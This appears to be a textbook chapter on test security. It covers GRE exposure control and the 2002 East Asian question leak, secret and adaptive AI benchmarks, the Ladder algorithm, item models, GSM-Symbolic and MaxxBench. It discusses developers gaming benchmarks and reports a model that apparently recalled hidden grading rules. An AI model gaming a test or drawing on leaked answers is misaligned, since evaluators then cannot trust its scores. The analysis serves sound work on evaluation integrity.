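Suppose an agency wants no item to reach more than 20% of test takers, but in simulations the computer selects one item for 80% of them. The agency sets P(A|S) for that item to 0.25, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. During the real test, each time the computer selects the item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shows the item only if the number is 0.25 or less. Otherwise, it sets the item aside for the rest of that person's test and considers the next most informative one. Holding back popular items makes the computer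 select others more often, so the agency has to repeat the simulations until every item stays within the limit.

Limiting how often each question is used makes each test slightly less precise, and an overall limit can still let a question be overused among test takers of similar ability. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* (Kelly, 1999) cites a simulation in which 20% of all test takers saw a very hard question, but almost 100% of the strongest did. Later methods set separate limits for different levels of ability, and Kelly reports that ETS was using one of them for the GRE.

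Limits of this kind work much better against one person with a good memory than against a group. Suppose each question reaches 20% of test takers, and 20 people with perfect memories take the test independently. The probability that at least one of them sees a given question is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. It falls to 64% if each question reaches 5% of test takers, and to 18% at 1%. If the test has 60 questions and uses its pool evenly, 20% exposure requires a pool of 300 questions, while 1% requires 6,000. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, found that with the exposure controls of the time, a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly, and concluded that testing agencies could not afford to solve the problem by writing more questions.

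### GRE questions online in East Asia

In August 2002, ETS announced that it would suspend the computer-based GRE in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), a notice on CERNET, China's education and research network, reproduces the announcement. Test takers had been memorizing questions and posting them with answers on Chinese- and Korean-language websites. Kaplan had also gathered memorized questions eight years earlier, but now anyone who could read the websites could use them.

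The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that average verbal scores rose by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. ETS did not know how many of the region's roughly 55,000 annual test takers had cheated. But even if each cheater in China gained 200 points, half the test takers there would have had to cheat to raise the average by 100.

The pattern of scores supports ETS's explanation. Among about 40 countries ETS examined, scores rose significantly only where the websites were in use. Government Technology reported that the sharp increase was confined to the verbal part of the test, which is hard to explain by a general improvement in students. A graduate adviser at the University of Texas also told CBS News, in *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, that every year someone arrived from China with a high verbal score and little or no English.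 However, ETS would not say when the questions had appeared online or when scores had begun to rise, so outsiders could not check whether the dates matched.

Students who had earned high scores honestly also suffered, because admissions officers could not tell them apart from the others. ETS went back to paper tests on two dates and retired the questions after use. It later planned a worldwide GRE that would use each question only once and drop the adaptive format, Times Higher Education reported. It then cancelled the plan because it could not guarantee a seat for everyone who needed the test, according to Diverse: Issues in Higher Education. Students in the four places did not take the whole GRE on a computer again until 2011, according to *ETS offers taker-friendly revised GRE test* (Yun, 2011).

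### Adaptive testing of AI models

AI evaluators have taken up adaptive testing mainly to save money. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that it should replace fixed benchmarks. Two of the eight authors work at ETS. According to the paper, running one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can take more than 4,000 hours of computing on specialized chips or cost $10,000. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues propose using earlier models' answers to estimate how difficult each item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, then testing new models with the same loop as the GRE. In one study they cite, 50 items from a benchmark of nearly 1,000 ranked models in much the same order as the full set (rank correlation 0.9).

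Adaptive selection can shorten a test even further. Truong and colleagues describe a trial on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 4,985 items. Adaptive selection reached 95% reliability after about 31 items, whereas 50 randomly chosen items did not reach it. Adaptive selection from only 1% of the bank also did worse than selection from the full bank. The method therefore greatly reduces the number of items each test needs, but somebody still has to build a large and varied bank.

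Thirty-one items can place a model on a safety scale, but they can't cover every kind of dangerous request. A model with a good overall score may still fail badly on one kind, so a reliable overall score may not be what the user of a safety benchmark needs. Truong and colleagues exclude safety evaluation from their general framework because the right response to a request depends on context and values.

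Zhuang and colleagues also expect adaptive testing to limit contamination because each model would see only some of the items, but the tests given to successive models from one company would probably overlap. Those models are likely to be similar in ability, and an adaptive test relies heavily on the items that best distinguish between test-takers. A company that tested many versions could gradually collect the useful part of the bank, as Kaplan's employees did with the GRE. The Stanford AIMS Lab likewise warns that giving too many items from one pool risks leaking them into training data.

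Item statistics are more useful for detecting a leak after it happens. Zhuang and colleagues suggest flagging a model that answers very hard items but misses easy ones, because it may have seen the hard ones before. An item may also be suspect if weak models answer it correctly more often than guessing would explain. In a controlled trial on three benchmarks, they found that contamination raised the estimated chance of guessing an item correctly.

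### Hiding the items and hiding where they come from

Developers can exploit a bank even if it never leaks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes the construct from two more concrete things that an evaluator might keep secret. The *set* is the particular items on a test. The *distribution* is the process that produces them, including which kinds of task appear and how often. GSM8K and FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, are both meant to measure mathematical ability, but their distributions have little in common.

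An evaluator who publishes the whole benchmark reveals both the set of questions and the distribution they come from, so a developer who cares only about the score can prepare the model for those questions alone.

Even if the evaluator hides the test set, announcing scores reveals information about it. For example, if entrants in a contest can see the questions but not the answers, one of them could submit hundreds of sets of random guesses, keep those that score above average, and combine them by majority vote. The combination would score well on this test but no better than chance on any other.

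Blum and Hardt devised the *Ladder algorithm* in 2015 to slow this kind of leak. In the Lab's version, the evaluator compares each new submission with the record, which is the best score published so far. If the submission beats the record by more than a set margin, plus a little random noise, the evaluator rounds its score and publishes it. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old record. For example, if the record is 70%, the margin is one point and there is no noise, a submission that scores 70.6% is shown "70%", while one that scores 71.8% is shown "72%". The entrant with the random guesses would see the same number almost every time and could not tell which guesses were lucky.

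The Lab also describes a version that compares a model's scores on the secret set and a public one. If the two scores are about the same, the evaluator publishes only the public score; otherwise, it publishes the secret score with some noise added. With suitable settings, a developer who is not gaming the test triggers a false alarm about 5% of the time, so information about the secret set leaks roughly 20 times more slowly.

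Other benchmarks replace their items instead of guarding them. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by having members of the public write a prompt and compare two models' answers. New items make old leaks worthless, but they come from the same distribution, which developers can learn about by studying past items. New York's mathematics test had the same weakness, because its percentage questions were new each year but nearly all alike. If a benchmark has too many competition-style problems, as in the Lab's example, replacing them with new ones of the same style won't help.

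### How many tasks to use

To hide the distribution as well, an evaluator can draw tasks at random from a wide range and keep changing the mixture. The Lab analyses this as a game in which the evaluator announces a procedure and the developer then decides how to train. If the evaluator scores one secret task chosen at random, the developer's best strategy is to prepare for everything that might come up. The resulting model falls short of the best possible one by at most

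4B × TV

where B is the largest difference that two models can show on one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's expectations are from the mix of tasks that actually matters. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The guarantee is weak in practice. If scores run from 0 to 1 and B is 1, a TV of 0.25 already allows the largest shortfall possible.

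Repeating the test creates a conflict. Using more tasks makes each score more precise, but it also teaches developers more about the distribution. The evaluator can compensate by finding important areas that the test neglects, for example from users' reports of failures, and moving the mixture towards them. What developers have learned then goes out of date. For a test that uses *k* tasks per round, the Lab gives the long-run loss as

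L(k) = σ²/k + k / (ρF + k)

Here σ is the noise in a single task's score, F is the number of possible tasks, and ρ is the share of the mixture that the evaluator corrects each round. The first term is the imprecision of the score and the second is the cost of gaming. The loss is smallest at

k* = σρF / (√(ρF) − σ)

provided that ρF is greater than σ². With noise of 1, 2,000 possible tasks and 5% correction per round, ρF is 100, and the best size is 100 / (10 − 1), or about 11 tasks.

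| Tasks per round | Imprecision | Gaming | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With faster correction, at 20% per round, the best test size rises to about 21 tasks and the loss falls to about 0.10. The Lab therefore recommends investing in correction above all.

These numbers illustrate the conflict, but they are a poor guide to the size of a real benchmark. If each task's score lies between 0 and 1, its noise cannot exceed 0.5, and at that value the best size falls to about 5 tasks, too few to separate similar models. By the Lab's rule, telling apart two models that differ by Δ requires about 4σ²/Δ² tasks, which is 400 for a difference of 5 points when the noise is 0.5. The loss formula gives such a small number because it adds imprecision to gaming and weights a unit of each equally.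 An evaluator who needs to rank close competitors would give much more weight to precision and accept more gaming.

### Publishing the construct but not the test

A secret distribution leaves developers unsure what to improve and outsiders unsure what a score means. To address this, the Lab publishes a precise description of the construct while keeping both the set and the distribution private. The evaluator also publishes one or more practice benchmarks that measure the same construct in a different way. Developers can train and test on these, and the evaluator checks whether their gains carry over to the private test.

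This works much like an audit test. If a model does well on the practice benchmark but worse on the private test than its practice score predicts, its developer may have prepared too narrowly. As with other audits, the private test may simply be harder for some models. The check would also miss gaming that every developer did to the same extent, because the evaluator would base its predictions on models with equally inflated practice scores. The Lab calls the proposal aspirational, and nobody has yet shown how closely scores on two tests of the same construct should agree.

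### Who owns the questions and who has seen them

A "private" benchmark may be hidden from the public but available to an AI developer. The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath and publishes only a few sample problems. In January 2025, it said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI was not free to disclose the arrangement until around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

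Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it would still have an advantage over its competitors. Developers who can read the problems learn what kinds of mathematics the test covers and can measure their progress on it whenever they like. The 50 held-out problems provide a partial check, because a model that did much better on the other 250 would look suspicious. But OpenAI could see the statements of the held-out problems and could in principle have paid experts to solve them.

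Ownership can also change after a benchmark is built. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, the company that made GSM1k.

Testing a model can reveal the questions too. If developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, an evaluator can run it on an offline computer and nobody else sees the test. But many leading models are closed and run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. The evaluator must send every question to those computers, so secrecy depends on the developer's rules for storing and using customers' data. The developer's logs may contain the exact wording of every question, whereas Kaplan's employees had to reconstruct questions from memory. The evaluator does not send the correct answers, but the developer could find many of them with help from experts or a stronger model.

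Some evaluators, such as the organizers of the ARC-AGI puzzles, send closed models only part of their secret material. The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a sealed computer system that draws the tasks, runs the test, releases only the agreed result, and keeps a log that auditors can check. The developer of a closed model would have to agree to run the model inside a system that the developer could not freely inspect.

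### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to catch an evaluator's mistakes. Because ETS did not release scored tests from the computerized GRE, students could not challenge an answer or the accuracy of a score. Legislators had to rely on ETS's own account of how many question pools it used, and the truth came out because a competitor tested the system and ETS sued the competitor. FairTest points out that no outside party validated ETS's later assurances about its larger pools either.

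New York's "truth-in-testing" law already required exam makers to disclose questions. FairTest's *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing* describes the lawsuit they filed against the law as the legislature was about to extend it to adaptive tests. The exam makers said that continuing to comply would do them irreparable harm. Supporters of the extension argued that secrecy already favoured anyone who could organize a group to memorize questions, and that disclosure would give every student the same access. The state later extended some of the law's provisions to adaptive exams.

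AI benchmarks also contain errors that outsiders can find. Truong and colleagues could identify the faulty items in GSM8K because its questions and answer key are public. If a private benchmark had as many faults, developers might see a model's score fall and be unable to find out why.

Outsiders can do some of this checking without seeing the questions. On a sound item, stronger models should do better than weaker ones. Zhuang and colleagues describe an item in SQuAD, a reading benchmark, on which weaker models did better, and its answer key turned out to contain an error. If a test's owner published each model's result on every numbered item but withheld the text, others could spot items like this and ask for an explanation. The published results would still reveal something about the test, and readers would still have to trust the owner to investigate.

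An evaluator can also retire items and publish them after a fixed time, as Scale AI promised to do with GSM1k. Outsiders can then check old scores thoroughly, though too late to affect decisions already based on them. The evaluator must then pay for replacements. GSM1k cost about $150 for each problem kept, and those were grade-school problems that ordinary annotators could write and check.

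## Generated variants of test questions

A computer program can produce replacement questions far more cheaply than the people who wrote GSM1k could. In *automatic item generation*, the program traditionally works from an *item model*, which is a question with some parts fixed and others variable. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example a + b = ?, where the program picks *a* and *b*. Each test taker can then get a different version, so knowing the answer to someone else's version doesn't help. But a test taker who knows the item model may still be able to raise their score without learning the subject.

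### How an item model works

Here is an item model for a word problem, with its variables in braces:

> A {container} holds {V} litres and already has {w} litres in it. {Name} fills the rest from a tap that runs at {r} litres a minute. How many minutes does this take?

The answer is (*V* − *w*) / *r*. A program that chose the numbers freely would sometimes put 90 litres in a 50-litre barrel, or give an answer of 7.38 minutes. The item model therefore needs constraints. *w* must be less than *V*, *V* − *w* must be a multiple of *r*, the answer must lie between, say, 5 and 40 minutes, and the container must be able to hold *V* litres.

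The table shows one question from this item model and three others that resemble it in different ways. A *close variant* keeps the content and style of the original and changes only surface details.

| Relation to the original | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya is filling a paddling pool that holds 200 litres from a tap that runs at 8 litres a minute. It already has 40 litres in it. How many minutes will the tap take to fill the rest? | 20 |
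| Close variant | Omar is filling a barrel that holds 150 litres from a tap that runs at 5 litres a minute. It already has 30 litres in it. How many minutes will the tap take to fill the rest? | 24 |
| Same content, new style | At what value of x does the line y = 8x + 40 reach a height of 200? | 20 |
| Same style, new content | Maya is filling a paddling pool that holds 200 litres from a tap that runs at 8 litres a minute. It already has 40 litres in it. What percentage of the pool is still empty? | 80 |

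Suppose a pupil has memorized the rule "subtract, then divide by the speed of the tap". The rule solves every close variant, but it doesn't help with the line, and it gives the wrong answer, 20, to the question about percentages.

Researchers at ETS studied item models as a way to fill the large question pools that adaptive tests need. *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items* (Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless, 2004) describes how developers start with a *parent item* that has the right difficulty and separates strong test takers sharply from weak ones, then vary the features that should not affect its difficulty. If the variants are equally hard, the testing agency can estimate the item model's difficulty once instead of trying out every question on real test takers.

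### Predicting difficulty from the reasoning an item needs

To decide which features are safe to vary, developers need to know what makes a question hard. In 1998 the psychologist Susan Embretson set out a method called the *cognitive design system*. Its users identify the mental work that an item demands, such as the number of reasoning steps, the degree of abstraction and the level of vocabulary, and predict the item's difficulty from those features. In the simplest version, the difficulty β from the item response model is a weighted sum:

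β = b₀ + b₁ × (reasoning steps) + b₂ × (abstraction) + …

Researchers estimate the weights from items whose difficulty they already know. Suppose b₀ is −1, each reasoning step adds 0.4, and the other features make no difference. The paddling pool problem takes two steps, a subtraction and a division, so β is −0.2. If α is 1 and nobody guesses, a person of average ability (θ = 0) has a 55% chance of solving it. Adding a leak that drains 3 litres a minute creates a third step, which raises β to 0.2 and lowers the chance to 45%. Changing Maya to Omar adds no steps, so it should not change the difficulty.

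Enright, Morley and Sheehan (1999), in *Items by Design*, applied similar thinking to GRE word problems. They built two families of problems with systematically varied features and studied how those features affected item statistics. They also asked whether this information could reduce the number of people needed to try out new items.

The predictions are useful but far from exact. Truong and colleagues cite a study of reading comprehension items for American pupils in grades 3 to 8, in which predicted and measured difficulty had a correlation of 0.77, so the features accounted for about 59% of the variation in difficulty. They say the approach works for reading comprehension and factual multiple-choice questions, but that researchers have not tested it on more complex tasks such as multi-step reasoning.

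### Practice on similar GRE questions

Morley and colleagues tested how much people gain from seeing a variant in advance. They recruited 406 American undergraduates who had not taken the GRE and gave them two mathematics tests of 27 questions each, with 45 minutes for each test. Everyone took the same second test, made up of retired GRE questions. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of six versions of the first test, which contained three kinds of question:

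- **Close variants** had the same mathematical structure as a question on the second test, but different names, numbers or settings.
- **Matched items** covered the same area of mathematics at about the same difficulty, but were otherwise different questions.
- **Appearance variants** looked like a question on the second test but needed different mathematics. If the original was about Mary and her bike, so was the appearance variant.

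The researchers divided the second test into three sets of nine questions. For each set, they compared students by the kind of question those students had practised on. The averages below are adjusted for differences in ability.

| Practised on | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close variants | 6.73 | 6.19 | 5.65 |
| Matched items | 6.92 | 5.72 | 5.23 |
| Appearance variants | 6.32 | 5.04 | 4.83 |

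Close variants helped in sets B and C, by nearly half a question out of nine, or about 5 percentage points. In set A they made no significant difference. Koretz and Béguin, who use the study to support their style audit items, describe close variants as easier in general, which slightly overstates these results. Appearance variants lowered scores more consistently. Students who had practised on them did worse in all three sets than those who had practised on matched items, though in set C the difference was just short of statistical significance. They apparently recognized how a question looked and tried the wrong method.

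Morley and colleagues worried that test takers could learn rules that work for only one item model, and invented the example of adding the two numbers whenever a question mentions jelly beans. They suggested pairing each item model with another that produces similar-looking questions with different mathematics, so that a test taker can't choose a method from appearance alone. Coaching schools might then teach students to tell the two kinds apart, but they would have to teach the mathematics to do it.

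This is a sensible idea, but the experiment did not directly test it. A direct test would check whether close variants helped less when the first test also contained appearance variants, but the published comparison combines both situations. The experiment also included only one short practice session. Half the students received explanations of the questions they had got wrong, which made no significant difference. Months of coaching might have a much larger effect, and Morley and colleagues advised ETS to assume that coaching schools would start teaching item models.

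### Interchangeable questions are easy to coach

A testing agency wants variants of a question to be nearly alike so that no applicant gets an easier version. The surest way to do this is to hold constant everything that might affect difficulty, including the style, but this also gives coaches a pattern to teach. Koretz and Béguin list item models among the sources of the repetition that makes tests predictable. They also cite a warning that very detailed curriculum standards can lead to item templates that teachers can coach directly.

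Generated questions can also make a test look more secure than it is. In the earlier example of a 60-question test, limiting each question to 1% of test takers required a pool of 6,000. An agency could generate that pool from 60 item models with 100 variants each. If every test contained one variant from each item model, no question would reach more than 1% of test takers, but every test taker would see all 60 item models. A group like Kaplan's employees would rarely see the same question twice and would still learn the whole test. The agency has to control the exposure of item models as well as questions. ETS limited both the number of variants from one parent and the number that could appear in a pool.

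How this affects validity depends on what the item model covers. A student who recognizes a rate problem and uses the right method is using mathematics that the test is meant to measure, while one who recognizes only the paddling pool has learned something much narrower. Both get the close variant right, so the agency needs questions in another style, or with other content, to tell them apart.

### Exams written by a language model

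A language model can write questions without a fixed template. Isley and colleagues tried this in American college courses in spring 2025, using OpenAI's o3-mini. For each course, the model was given the syllabus and past assignments and wrote a multiple-choice question. A second call to the same model acted as a judge and rated the question good or bad. The program then added the rated question to the instructions as an example for the next attempt. Once there were 20 good questions, a final check removed any that were unsuitable or whose answer the judge disputed. The ten hardest remaining questions became the exam.

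The study covered 91 classes and 1,686 students. In 71 classes, students took the generated exams. In the other 20, all in statistics, they answered questions from a practice exam for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, an American standardized test for secondary school students. Everyone had taken the same test of quantitative reasoning at the start of term, which let the researchers put all the questions on one scale.

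| | Generated questions | AP Statistics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty (β) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (α) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Average reliability at the exam's most precise point | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The generated questions were easier, and they separated stronger from weaker students about as well as the AP questions did. The comparison is limited because Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random and could compare them with expert questions only in statistics. Even so, the results suggest that a program can now write usable exam questions for courses that have no question bank. The study did not test resistance to coaching, since no class prepared for one generated exam by studying another. The questions a language model writes may also follow patterns that students could learn from enough examples.

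### GSM-Symbolic's templates

AI researchers have used item models to check whether benchmark scores depend on familiar wording. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. In one problem, Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and buying a tube of bouncy balls brings her total to 62 toys. The question asks how many balls were in the tube. The template varies Sophie's name, the relative she is looking after and all the numbers, and requires the counts of the four kinds of toy to add up to the total.

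The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 tests of 100 questions each. They read ten examples from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They also changed only the names or only the numbers to see which mattered more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original problems | New names | New numbers | Both new |
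|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names in the questions did not lower these four models' scores, but changing only the numbers lowered some of them. Changing both lowered scores further for three of the four. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants.

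Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Scores on such problems were lower than on GSM8K by 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The researchers concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

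### Objections to the conclusions from GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the differences among the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, and its scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. But a short test produces differences like these by chance. If a test taker has a 79.1% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard deviation of the score is

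√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 4.1 points

The variation expected by chance is somewhat smaller if some questions are easier than others. Gemma2-9B's scores varied no more than those of a pupil of the same average ability would. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed, but they report no pupils' scores.

The drop from the original problems is stronger evidence in the case of Gemma2-9B, whose score of 87.0% on the originals is more than two standard deviations above its mean of 79.1% on the new versions. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was on the high side of the model's scores on the new versions. But these 21 results are not independent, because every model took the same 100 original problems. If the new versions happened to be a little harder, most of the models' scores would drop together.

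Larger numbers may have made the new versions harder. The researchers tried to keep the numbers close to those in GSM8K, and they report that models could still do the arithmetic accurately. But in the Sophie template they print, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, compared with 62 and 14 in the original question.

Harder arithmetic can't easily explain the results for Phi-3-medium. It should have lowered the model's score as soon as the numbers changed, but the score fell only when the names changed too. This would make sense if the model could recognize a problem from either its names or its numbers. Phi-3-small's score fell to 83.7% when the numbers changed and was the same when the names changed too, which harder arithmetic explains just as well as memory does.

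An irrelevant detail makes a math problem harder, even for a reader who has never seen the original, so the low scores on problems with such details did not show that the 2024 models' GSM8K scores were inflated. They did reveal a weakness in those models, since ignoring irrelevant information is arguably part of mathematical reasoning.

### Consistency across variants in 2026

The leading models now handle changes of this kind much better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple questions about arithmetic, following rules, everyday reasoning and reading images. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names, clause order or visual layout.

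The Google researchers asked each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times in a row. If a model answered *c* of its six tries correctly, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. One mistake in six tries reduces this chance from 1 to one third. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so a model that made one mistake in 24 tries would have an accuracy of 96% but a family score of 33%.

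| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Every model in the table solved nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. The strict measure magnifies small differences, so Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16. Refusals to answer account for 4.4 of those points.

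On mathematics and rule-following, the nine best models answered every question correctly in 83% to 98% of families. Problems with images were harder, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. GSM-Symbolic's irrelevant details exposed a similar weakness, which now causes a small share of the mistakes on this test.

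The originals had never been public, so the results help in interpreting other studies. Among the 12 best models, scores on originals and variants differed by at most 4.5 points. The original was the most-failed question in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected by chance. Changing the surface details did not systematically lower scores when neither version was familiar.

Questions that people consider equivalent can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Reviewers had confirmed that all four questions in one spatial reasoning family followed the same logic, but 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three drew 11 combined. An evaluator who estimated the family's difficulty from one question could be badly wrong about another.

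The low scores on all 16 tries don't show how reliable models are in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. They also don't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked people to answer all four questions in a family four times. Four people tried each original question once and answered 90.8% correctly, slightly below the single-try score of any of the top 12 models on the full set. The researchers had kept only originals that at least three of the four people solved.

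### Altered coding tasks in MaxxBench

MaxxBench applies the idea of variants to long programming tasks. It starts from DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 software tasks in 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and did not add the solutions to the projects, so models could not have learned them from the projects' later code. An AI agent works on each task without internet access, and a program checks how the finished software behaves.

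Leading models have similar scores on DeepSWE. In the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), nine recent models score between 63.7% and 75.2%, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 73.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2%. If one model's score were inflated by a few points, its rank could therefore change considerably.

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench in October 2026. They changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the model solutions and tests to match. One kind of change, for example, requires filenames to be in lower case. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a replication with two models:

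| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The researchers ran each original task four times and each altered task twice. If every run were independent, the standard error of each drop would be about 4 points. Runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the uncertainty may be larger, but chance is unlikely to explain both drops. The researchers suggest that the models may be overfitted to the benchmark, meaning that they do better on familiar tasks than their general ability would allow.

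The altered tasks may also be harder. A new requirement gives the agent one more thing to get wrong, and an unusual one may conflict with good programming habits the agent learned elsewhere. An agent that capitalizes a filename out of habit fails the altered task even if it has never seen the original. Even without any memory of the benchmark, one extra requirement would cause about the drops in the table if each model missed it a little under a fifth of the time (0.758 × 0.82 ≈ 0.62 and 0.838 × 0.82 ≈ 0.69).

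The replication paper's main text reports no check on the difficulty of the altered tasks. The updated model solutions show that the altered tasks are possible, but not that they are as easy as the originals. The spatial reasoning family in Humanity's First Exam is a reason for caution about judging difficulty by eye. GSM1k's builders could compare difficulty using older models and human solvers, and some models' scores held up while others fell. In this replication, both models' scores fell by similar amounts, so the results can't distinguish a harder test from overfitting in the same way.

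A control experiment could do so. Someone could write new tasks in pairs, one plain and one with the same kind of alteration that MaxxBench uses, and keep both secret. If models lost 13 points between the two versions, the alterations would explain the whole original drop. If they lost 3, about 10 points of that drop would probably come from familiarity with DeepSWE. Reading the failed attempts would also help, because it would be hard to explain by difficulty alone why an agent solved the original task in detail and ignored the new instructions. More direct evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a different benchmark, where it recalled hidden grading rules.

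### Training on the generator

A developer with access to a test's generator can produce unlimited practice questions. GSM-Symbolic's templates are public, so anyone can generate thousands of versions of each problem. A model trained on these versions can do well on new ones by learning the procedure for each template instead of memorizing answers. It needs about 100 short procedures, such as subtracting the known toys from the total, to do well on every test the generator can produce. It could also learn the usual range of the numbers and that answers are whole numbers, which would help it notice some of its mistakes.

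GSM-Symbolic provides evidence of how much a model can gain from close variants of a question. Gemma-2B, a small and weak model, solved only 12.1% of the GSM8K problems and 4.7% of the problems with irrelevant details. Its score on the latter rose to 48.3% when the prompt for each problem included eight worked examples from the same template. With eight examples from other templates, which also contained irrelevant details, it scored 3.1%. The model improved only when it had the right procedure to copy, so the gain did not come from better mathematical ability. These examples were in the prompt rather than the training data, but a developer who trained a model on the generator's output would be giving it the same kind of help.

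An evaluator can limit this by keeping whole templates secret, not just particular questions, and comparing scores on the secret and public templates. Pairing templates that look alike but need different mathematics, as Morley and colleagues proposed for the GRE, would also make memorized procedures less reliable.

How much training on generated questions undermines a test depends on how much of the skill being tested the generator covers. A model trained until it never fails on a generator that can produce any multiplication problem has learned to multiply. But if the generator produces only problems about filling pools, the same training could lead to an equally high score with very little mathematical ability.

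## Tests of transfer to unfamiliar problems

*Transfer* means using something learned in one setting to solve a problem in a different one. To test it, some designers set problems unlike anything the test taker has practised, rather than variants of familiar ones. A coach can't drill pupils on a kind of problem that has never appeared, but can still teach general habits, such as drawing a diagram or trying a simpler case first. Those habits help with most problems and are usually part of the ability being tested.

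Good transfer problems are hard to build. Each one has to be new to everyone who takes the test, yet solvable with knowledge they all share. Otherwise it mainly measures who knows the relevant facts. Designers also struggle to predict how hard an unfamiliar problem will be. If the solution depends on one insight, a single problem gives little evidence of a person's ability, so a reliable test needs many different problems. Each problem also stops being new after the first sitting, because coaches can add it to their lessons.

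### The fortress and the tumour

A classic experiment shows how easily people fail to apply what they know. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

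Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. In the fourth and fifth experiments, students memorized this story for what they thought was a memory test, then tried the tumour puzzle.

| What the students had | Found the solution |
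|---|---|
| No story | Under 10% |
| The story and two irrelevant ones, no hint | 20% (3 of 15) |
| The story and two irrelevant ones, with a hint | 92% (11 of 12) |
| The story alone, before any hint | 43% (16 of 37) |
| The same 37 students, after a hint | 76% |

The hint said only that one of the stories might help. Students with and without it remembered the fortress story equally well, so the difference came from noticing that the story was relevant. The 20% figure probably overstates transfer, since only one of those three students seems to have used the story. The groups were small and worked on a single puzzle, but later work found a similar pattern. Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarize the 1980 experiments and a 1983 series: about 10% of people solved the puzzle with no story, about 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% after a hint.

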